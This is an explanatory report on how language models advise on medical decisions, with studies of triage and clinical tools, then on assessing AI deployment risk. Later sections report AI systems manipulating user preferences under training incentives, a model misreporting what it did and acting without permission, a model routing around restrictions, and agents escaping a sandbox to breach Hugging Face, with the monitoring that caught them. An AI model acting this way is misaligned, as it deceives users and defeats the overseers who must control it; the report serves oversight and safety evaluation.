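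Questionnaires avoid some of these problems by asking about everyday activities, such as reading or driving, and converting the replies into a utility. Dou and colleagues found that a questionnaire designed for eye conditions distinguished best between people with mild and severe symptoms. But the conversion relies on the general public's values, so it can't show how much this patient minds being short-sighted. The questionnaire's average utility for short-sighted people was 0.83, lower than the invented utility of a lasting complication. With that figure, the calculation would favour surgery even if a complication were certain.

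### Decision aids

A *decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a patient's options, gives the evidence on each and helps the patient work out which features matter most to them. It doesn't usually reduce the patient's values to a single number. An aid for eye surgery might show the chance of lasting dry eye beside the chance of still needing glasses, and include a question about how much the reader would mind each.

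*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), the latest Cochrane review, combines 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and covers 71 decisions. It compares decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
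| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Uncertainty about one's own values | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No significant difference | 22 |

There is strong evidence that decision aids help people learn more and feel clearer about what they want. The evidence is weaker that they help people make choices that fit their values, which is the result that matters most here. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* rates the evidence for that result as only moderate because few of the trials measured it. Measuring it also requires eliciting people's values, which has the problems described above. The lack of any effect on regret is harder to interpret, because regret also depends on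 luck.

An aid also covers only the features its designer chose. Someone who cares most about swimming without contact lenses may find that the aid leaves this out. Talking to a doctor can bring out such a concern, and in principle talking to a language model can too.

### Whether models ask first

A patient who types "Should I have laser eye surgery?" leaves out almost everything that determines the answer. Models did poorly at asking for missing information on HealthBench, the medical test described earlier. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split full instructions for tasks such as programming and mathematics across several messages, and the performance of 15 models fell by 39% on average. Models often filled the gaps with assumptions and committed to an answer too early, then failed to recover when the missing details arrived. Newer models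 may do better. However, those tasks had checkable answers, whereas a patient may never notice that a model has wrongly assumed their values.

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for asking questions. In the loop used so far, the judge scores a single reply, and "How much do your glasses bother you?" contains no advice to score, because its value comes from improving the later recommendation. In the example with two equal groups of patients, giving everyone the same advice gained at most 0.005, while fitting the advice to each person gained 0.0075, so a question that reveals which group someone belongs to is worth 0.0025. It is worth asking if the patient's time and trouble in answering come to less than that. A question that couldn't change the advice is worth nothing, even if it sounds caring.

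### Rewarding the whole conversation

A *multi-turn reward* credits a reply for what happens later in the conversation. *CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, does this by simulation.

1. The policy writes a possible reply, which may be a question.
2. Another language model plays the user and continues the conversation with the policy for a few turns.
3. A scoring system rates the conversation by how well it served the user's goal and how much of the user's effort it took.
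4. The average rating over several simulated continuations becomes the reward for the original reply.

In a test with 201 people doing writing tasks, a model trained this way raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. In these tasks, users could see for themselves whether the result was what they wanted. The hindsight simulation by Liang and colleagues, described earlier, extends the idea by also simulating what happens after the customer acts on the advice.

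Both methods need a simulated person whose preferences the developer has already defined. A simulated patient might rate glasses at exactly 0.97 and say so when asked. Real patients may be unsure, and may change their minds as they learn more. A policy trained with the simulated patient would learn to find out what someone prefers, but not to help them work out what they prefer.

Training can also reward the policy for changing what people want. Suppose the reward uses the patient's values at the end of the conversation. A person who starts at 0.99 should keep their glasses and gains nothing from the advice. If the policy talks them down to 0.97 by dwelling on steamed-up lenses, surgery appears to gain them 0.015, and the policy earns a higher reward even though neither the operation nor their eyes have changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing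 and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that common training methods can reward a system for influencing its users' preferences.

Scoring the advice by the values the patient stated at the start would remove this incentive, but it would also penalise a policy for helping someone realise that they had overestimated how much they would mind dry eyes. To separate the two cases, someone would have to judge whether the patient changed their mind for good reasons, which is another open-ended question.

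### The values a model brings

A model that recommends an option without asking what the person values still has to weigh the possible outcomes somehow, and a prompt can easily change how it does so. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (2024), Yu, Healey and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a child should have growth hormone. The model favoured treatment when they told it to answer as the child's specialist and opposed it when they told it to answer for the insurer. A company that offers medical advice could give its model a similar instruction, and the patient would see only the recommendation.

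Models also favour particular answers without such instructions. They already did so before the debates on subjective questions, and the model judges of scientific answers described earlier apparently gave different weight to completeness. Two models with the same medical knowledge could therefore give different answers about surgery for reasons unrelated to the patient.

A model's values are hard to measure well enough to warn users about them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that measurements of models' cultural values were unstable when the question format changed. People's answers to the time trade-off have a similar weakness, but a person can reflect on two conflicting answers and decide which to stand by.

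### Predicting a patient's preferences

Instead of asking patients what they want, a system could predict it, which is most appealing when a patient is unconscious. A relative usually decides in such cases, and a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, found that these surrogates predicted patients' treatment wishes correctly 68% of the time. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on a person's own writing and records to predict their wishes more accurately.

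Evidence from outside medicine is discouraging so far. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave language models detailed survey answers from real people and had the models predict the same people's responses in 19 new studies. The average correlation between predicted and actual answers was about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect.

Predictions about eye surgery would need to be very precise, since 0.97 and 0.99 lead to opposite advice. They would also lack a reliable target, because even if a system perfectly predicted the time trade-off answers collected by Dou and colleagues, its agreement with the same people's answers to the gamble would be only 0.111.

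Mulley and colleagues suggest a more modest use of prediction. A doctor would start with a provisional guess about what the patient cares about, based on data from similar patients, and revise it in conversation. A model could use the same kind of data to choose its first question. Even this use of personal information needs care, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile just before a message made models more likely to agree when they shouldn't.

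### Machine paternalism and mere agreement

*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) lists *machine paternalism* among the ethical concerns about medical AI. This happens when a system runs on fixed values and so disregards those of the individual patient. In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall gave the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology. Watson ranked cancer treatments with the aim of extending life, although some patients would accept a shorter life with less suffering. The ranking looked like a medical finding, so a patient or doctor could easily overlook the value judgement in it.

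Following a patient's wishes too literally leads to sycophancy. Someone who writes "I'm sick of glasses and I want the surgery" may also believe, wrongly, that the operation never causes lasting dry eye, and their wish may depend on that belief. A system that simply supports them leaves the mistake uncorrected.

Mulley and colleagues offer a way between the two. They want doctors to work out what a patient *would* choose if fully informed, which may differ both from what the patient first asks for and from what the doctor would choose. If a well-informed patient's decision fits their stated priorities, the doctor should support it. If it doesn't, the doctor should point out the conflict and encourage further thought. (Mulley and Elwyn both had ties to organisations that produce decision aids, which support this kind of conversation.)

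A model following this approach would correct a patient's factual mistakes but accept how much they value each outcome. Suppose a lorry driver says that clear night vision matters more to them than anything, and then says they want eye surgery. The model would point out the risk of glare at night. If the driver understood the risk and still wanted the operation, the model would help them prepare for it. An outside judge who saw only that last reply might mistake it for flattery, because the warning came earlier in the conversation. This is another reason to base the reward on more than a single reply.

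The line between facts and weights isn't always clear. Someone who says "I couldn't cope with dry eyes" is partly making a forecast, and the evidence on adaptation suggests that it may be wrong. It would be paternalistic for a system to override the forecast, but accepting it without comment might leave the person to decide based on a mistake. The system could instead describe how people with lasting dry eye say they manage, and then ask the person again.

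Listing the considerations without recommending anything doesn't solve the problem either. Mulley and colleagues insist that doctors should give a recommendation to patients who ask for one, after checking what matters most to them. A model could make its recommendation conditional, for example by advising surgery if the person would give up more than nine months of life to stop needing glasses. Many people would find the break-even risk or a description of two typical patients easier to use.

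### When the asker isn't the one at risk

Fitting the answer to the asker's values makes sense when the asker will live with the result. But when a company asks about the risks of deploying an AI system, many of the people the system could harm never asked and may not know it exists. Fitting the answer to the company's values is then a mistake, because the model would judge other people's losses by how much risk the company's managers are comfortable with.

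Suppose a hospital is considering a system that decides which patients to see first. It would improve the lives of 900 patients by 0.01 each and worsen the lives of 100 patients, whose language it handles badly, by 0.05 each. The total gain is 9 − 5 = 4, so the average effect is positive. If the hospital counts losses to the smaller group double, the total becomes 9 − 10 = −1. Medical facts don't determine which sum to use. In the surgery example, the same patient risked dry eyes and might no longer need glasses, whereas here one group is harmed and another benefits.

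Allen and colleagues propose a procedure for valuing such harms in medicine. The people introducing a system first estimate how bad each harm would seem to a reasonable person, then adjust the estimates after discussions with patients and the public. They also check that no group bears a disproportionate share of the harm, and may deploy the system only where it would clearly help. The discussions include people the hospital would not otherwise have asked, but somebody still chooses who takes part and how much their views change the estimates. The clinicians introducing the system make the final judgment of risks against benefits by discussing it among themselves, and they may have their own reasons to want the system.

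A useful answer to the deployment question would therefore report harms and benefits separately for each group and show which ways of weighing them would change the conclusion. Allen and colleagues would let patients who deal with the system directly refuse it and see a person instead. That lets each patient make part of the decision, but people who receive convincing fraudulent messages written with an AI system have no such choice.

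## What happens when people take medical questions to current models

Even when a model can answer a medical question correctly, the person asking may end up no better off. The person may leave out a crucial fact, the model may reply without a follow-up question about it, or the person may misunderstand a good reply. Testing models on medical exams doesn't detect these problems, because each question already contains the facts needed to answer it. Researchers have therefore begun to test models with members of the public, patients and clinicians. These studies mostly cover diagnosis and how soon someone needs care, questions that usually have clearer answers than whether to have laser eye surgery.

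### A model alone and a person using it

In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study from the University of Oxford. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

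The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
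| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in their final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. At that ratio, if 33% of model users named a relevant condition, about 46% of the control group would.

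The comparison between models and people slightly favours the models. An answer counted as right if it named at least one relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be counted as right, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But this doesn't explain why the control group did better under the same rule.

Participants failed at the two tasks for different reasons. On their own, the models almost always named a relevant condition, so most of the participants' failures to name one came from the exchange between model and user. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average, so participants would have chosen wrongly in more than four cases out of ten even if they had all passed on the whole scenario and followed the model's advice. Choosing an action is closer to the surgery question than naming a condition is, and the models alone were worse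 at it.

### Where the help is lost

The table shows two drops in how often a relevant condition was named. On average, the models named one 95% of the time when they had the full scenario and 69% of the time in conversation, a drop of 26 percentage points. The larger drop, at least another 34 points, came between the conversation and the participant's final answer, after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

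In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out some necessary information. Seven of those participants added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. Patients often can't know which details matter. Someone asking about eye surgery might not mention their over-the-counter eye drops, because they don't think of dry eyes as a medical condition.

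**What the model fails to ask.** When a patient's account is incomplete, a doctor asks questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests skip this stage because they present a problem that somebody has already formulated in medical terms. It calls the difference between such a problem and a real patient's account the *preformulation gap*. It also cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they eventually accepted in 66 cases.

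*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests why models might be poor at this. Early training teaches a model to continue the text in front of it, which gives it little practice at noticing what is missing, and later training steers it towards replies that people prefer. The paper doesn't measure these effects, but its argument fits the earlier point that scoring one reply at a time gives a model little credit for asking a question.

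**What the user takes from the reply.** The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained their decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Participants also could not tell how much the advice depended on their wording, because they saw only the replies they received themselves. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

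Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. How well they did on a scenario was also unrelated to how well real people did on it. This is a problem for training methods that reward a model for how a simulated conversation turns out, such as CollabLLM. The simulated users in the Oxford study only had instructions to act as patients, and a more careful simulation might behave more like people. Without a better simulation, a model could learn to advise patients who report their symptoms fully and follow its suggestions sensibly, but then have to advise real patients who do neither.

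The Oxford participants were not ill, so they lacked the fear and the first-hand knowledge of their symptoms that real patients have. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises more encouraging research by Cotte and colleagues, who found that using an AI platform for assessing symptoms made patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate use of healthcare. They tracked the care patients intended to seek and also the care they actually sought, which can't be measured in an experiment with imagined illnesses.

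### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine published a study of how it handles *triage*, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. No patients took part. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions. They then compared the chatbot's 960 responses with the judgement of three physicians.

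According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases and not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and of approaching respiratory failure.

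epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift towards less urgent care when symptoms were played down. If the chance of such a shift were otherwise 10%, this would raise it to about 57%. Patients often play down their symptoms, and someone hoping for eye surgery might well write that their eyes are "only a bit dry".

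The test also didn't let the chatbot ask questions, as a doctor would with an unclear case. The chatbot had to reply with one of four letters, using only the information in the message. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, objected that the company had designed the chatbot for follow-up questions and that only a limited number of people could use it so far.

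Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format mattered. They point out that the 52% figure comes from only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis. Each case had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent answers to 33 of the 64. It gave one such answer across the basic versions of the four cases.

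They then gave the basic versions of all 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the medical facts the same but changed the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

| Message and answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 cases | Not urgent enough, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one-letter answer | 81.8% | 17% |
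| A patient's wording, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 21% |
| A patient's wording, answer in the model's own words | 78.7% | 50% |

Letting the models answer freely more than doubled the apparent failure rate in emergencies. In all of these apparent failures, however, the model recommended same-day care, which was scored as care within 24 to 48 hours. In 60% of the free answers to the four emergencies, the model advised seeking more urgent care depending on something it asked the patient to check or report. The test ended after one message, so the patient couldn't reply as they could in a real conversation.

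The multiple-choice format could also hide good advice. In a separate experiment, using an asthma case the researchers devised, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models gave the right answer every time in both formats.

We therefore can't conclude that ChatGPT Health gives dangerous advice to 52% of people with emergencies. The newer results don't show that it is safe either, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and "see someone today" may be too slow for a person struggling to breathe. Neither study shows what patients would have replied, or whether they would have gone to hospital.

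### When the model asks the questions

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) leads the conversation, as a doctor would. Google first tested it in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), where actors played patients in 149 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and primary care physicians by text chat. The physicians weren't used to consulting this way, which put them at a disadvantage.

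*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults who had booked an urgent appointment at a clinic in Boston first talked by text to AMIE, which works in stages.

1. AMIE asks about the main complaint.
2. It asks further questions, chosen according to the diagnoses it is considering and the information it still lacks.
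3. It summarises what it has understood, so that the patient can correct it.
4. It suggests possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with their doctor, and answers questions.

The doctor then receives the conversation and a summary of it. Two patients had to leave the study because their conversations turned to pregnancy or mental health, which the study excluded. In both cases, the records gave a different reason for the visit, so a test built from those records would have missed what the patient wanted to discuss.

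AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they sometimes stepped in. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the version of the study published in *The Lancet* in October 2026, reports one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and clinical clarifications in five cases.

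Other physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

The doctors had read AMIE's conversation before 44 of the visits, so the two sets of opinions weren't independent. The doctors could also examine their patients, which AMIE couldn't. In 52 cases nobody confirmed the final diagnosis with a test, so AMIE's suggestions may have influenced some of the diagnoses the researchers used to grade it. The patients had to speak English, use a computer and have a complaint that wasn't an emergency, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients.

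AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, without any extra medical training. Its developers gave it instructions for each stage and a running record of the information it had and what was still missing. This suggests that a model can be made to ask good questions without more medical training. However, the study didn't compare AMIE with the same model without these stages, so we can't tell how much they helped.

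The study also had no group of patients who saw a doctor without talking to AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's health. According to Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ*, a Vietnamese news report, Google plans a trial across the United States that will compare visits with and without AMIE.

### Help for clinicians

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gives a model's advice to its clinicians. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background and checks the clinician's notes at important points in a visit. A green mark means it has found no problem, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red alert stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. Penda used GPT-4o because it responded quickly enough to be useful during a visit.

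*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group, or one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff from Penda and OpenAI carried out the study.

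Errors in notes are a proxy for harm to patients. During the study, the share of visits in which the AI group's notes first triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians improving, but some may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. The measured reduction in treatment errors also depended on the judge. It was 22% when GPT-4.1 was the judge and 13% when physicians were.

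Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed this with a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics in 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without access to AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. These raw rates are misleading because the two groups came from a different mix of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group but 401 to the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the data were compatible with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear effect on patients' health, though a small benefit remains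 possible. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

Reviewers again rated the AI group's notes more highly, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. Better plans may improve health only slightly in clinics where treatment rarely fails, or the effects may take longer than 14 days to appear. A study that only rated the notes would have made AI Consult look more useful to patients than the trial could confirm.

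### What a clinician can check

Njeri, a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect (Michigan Public, 2026). If a chatbot had warned a parent at home about the baby's heart, the parent could not have checked the warning there and would have had to trust it, ignore it or take the child to a clinic.

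But people who can check advice don't always use it well. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision to follow the advice or not was justified in 28.4% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, the most common mistake was probably following too little of it. Bean and colleagues also cite research in which physicians who used a language model diagnosed patients less accurately than the model did alone.

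AI Consult works from the notes of a clinician who has already questioned and examined the patient, so much of the work that went wrong in the Oxford study is done before it gives advice. The advice was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4% of the reviewed alerts, but the clinician could still reject it. The Oxford participants had to describe the problem, judge the reply and decide what to do without medical training.

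### Newer models

The studies with people used models that are now old. The Oxford participants took part in autumn 2024, Penda used GPT-4o in 2025, and AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5. Newer models know more medicine, and some now rival or exceed physicians on difficult diagnostic tests, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*. This could improve advice about what to do, which the models in the Oxford study often got wrong even when they had all the facts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six newer models, which chose an acceptable level of urgency about 80% of the time, but we can't compare this with the Oxford study's 56.3% because the cases and scoring were different.

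Giving a model more medical knowledge helps much less when a patient leaves out an important symptom or misunderstands the reply. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether improvements in newer models will reach real users or only widen the gap between how well the model does alone and how well people do with it. AMIE gives some reason for optimism about the questions a model asks. There is less evidence about whether patients draw the right conclusion from a model's answers, because AMIE's patients went on to see a doctor.

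### From symptoms to eye surgery

These studies all concern symptoms or ordinary primary care, so they don't measure how well models advise people about optional operations. They do suggest where such advice could go wrong. In the earlier example, the model could warn the lorry driver about glare because the driver had mentioned night vision. A driver who asks only about cost, and isn't asked about work, may get a reply that leaves out glare.

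Someone considering surgery has more time than someone with a sudden headache, and can't have the operation without seeing a surgeon. If a model wrongly encourages a person with thin corneas, the surgeon should discover the problem when measuring the corneas. But if a model wrongly discourages someone, that person may never make an appointment, so a surgeon may never get the chance to correct the mistake. A surgeon may also misjudge what the patient cares about most.

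A model could help with this by questioning the patient before the appointment, as AMIE does. It could ask about dry eyes, work and what bothers them about glasses, then send the surgeon a summary. In the Boston study, doctors read AMIE's conversation with the patient before 44 visits. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that doctors said the conversation helped them prepare for 33 of those visits and could have changed their approach in 25.

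Researchers would also need a different way to score advice on preference-sensitive decisions. The Oxford study could count an action as right because three doctors had agreed on it. For these decisions, agreement with specialists would show only whether a model had the medical facts right. Researchers would have to measure whether patients understood the risks and chose according to their own priorities, as some trials of decision aids do.

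## Assessing the risks of deploying an AI system

A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation has gone wrong for earlier patients, but a company assessing the risks of deploying an AI system usually has no such record because the system is new. Assessing the risks means working out which harms are possible, how likely and how bad each one would be, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some of these questions provide a much better training signal than others.

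### The parts of the question

The hospital in the earlier example was considering a system that decides which patients to see first. The table shows what training could reward in an assessment of that system.

| Part of the question | What training could reward | What the reward would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms are possible? | Naming harms that experts listed or that similar systems caused | Harms that nobody has thought of |
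| How likely is each one? | Forecasts that match later incident records | Rare harms, and harms that a warning prevented |
| How bad would it be? | Accurate estimates of injuries, delays and costs | How to weigh one patient's injury against delays for many |
| Do the safeguards suffice? | Finding cases that get past them | Cases that no tester tried |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Applying the hospital's stated limit correctly | Whether the limit is right |

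Tests give a usable estimate of how often common failures happen, but little information about rare ones. Suppose the hospital tries the system on 1,000 past patients and finds no dangerous mistakes. The true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, because a system with that rate would make no mistakes in 1,000 cases about 5% of the time. At that rate, a hospital with 100,000 patients a year would expect 300 dangerous mistakes a year. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a dangerous mistake, and the test patients would have to resemble the future ones.

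Developers often set a threshold for severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A judge could score forecasts of whether an event would cross that threshold. But no measurement can show that the definition is correct to treat that many deaths as comparable to that much money.

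Whether safeguards are enough depends on who will use the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Assessors therefore can't simply reuse an assessment of Fable 5.1 for the other form, Claude Mythos 5.1.

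The last part of the question depends most on values. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open who decides what is unacceptable. OpenAI's leaders said that society should decide a much larger question, how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could learn to predict what people would decide, but predicting correctly would not give it the authority to decide for them.

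### System cards and risk reports

Developers now publish much of their risk assessment in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested it. A *risk report* combines evidence of this kind into an overall argument about how dangerous a developer's models are.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, bases its conclusion about risk largely on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable model for general use at the time. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5 posed very low *alignment risk*, roughly the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, and Anthropic's tests found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, likewise concluded that the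 model did not advance beyond the capabilities of the company's most capable one.

Comparing the risks of two models is easier than measuring the absolute risk of one, because the developer can give both models the same tasks. It is also a sensible way to avoid repeating work for a minor upgrade. But if Anthropic's tests missed a dangerous tendency in Fable 5, they would probably miss it in Opus 5 too.

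Small increases in risk can also add up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. If each of ten successive models were 20% riskier than the one before, the last would carry about six times the original risk, even if no single increase looked alarming. A rating of "very low" is also impossible to score against what happens. If a developer instead put the chance of a specified incident within a year at 0.5%, others could compare that forecast with the outcome and check the developer's calibration over many such forecasts.

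The conclusion also depends on how a dangerous capability is defined. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the AI commentator thezvi objects that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new chemical and biological threats. A model used to meet the threshold if it could significantly help people planning an attack. Now it must be able to substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, which is harder. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but thezvi argues that it weakened Anthropic's policy. A model could be trained to apply either definition perfectly and still not help anyone choose between them.

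A company can also decide against a release by comparing the new model with its predecessor, without needing to estimate the probability of a disaster. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe.

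### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate them, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident lets researchers compare a developer's earlier assessments with a serious failure.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, applied the company's catastrophic-risk assessment process to models it had released externally. It covered internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The agents that breached Hugging Face were still in a research environment, so an assessment that began at release would have started too late. The exception for internal use could have covered an escape, but OpenAI's later changes suggest that its precautions during research had been too weak.

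OpenAI had also seen a warning sign in a model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often looked for a way round it. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the model also published them on a public website. OpenAI's standard tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added software that monitored whole sessions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

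That report covered employees' use of one model, so the Hugging Face incident doesn't prove it wrong. But a reader who took it as evidence about OpenAI's agents in general would have been too confident. The earlier tests had missed the behaviour because they resembled shorter tasks. Internal use also differed from a security test, so a good record there was limited evidence of how agents would behave in one.

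One incident is weak evidence about a probability, since an assessor who had put the chance of a breach at 2% might still have been well calibrated, but it is much stronger evidence about the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

OpenAI had already changed its procedures by then. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the urgency: the incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring,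 which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

OpenAI then ran the recorded activity from July through the new monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach. A new escape in September was a harder test than this replay, because the designers had already known what happened in July. The monitoring flagged the new escape within 15 minutes, but the sandbox had again failed to prevent it.

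### Safety cases

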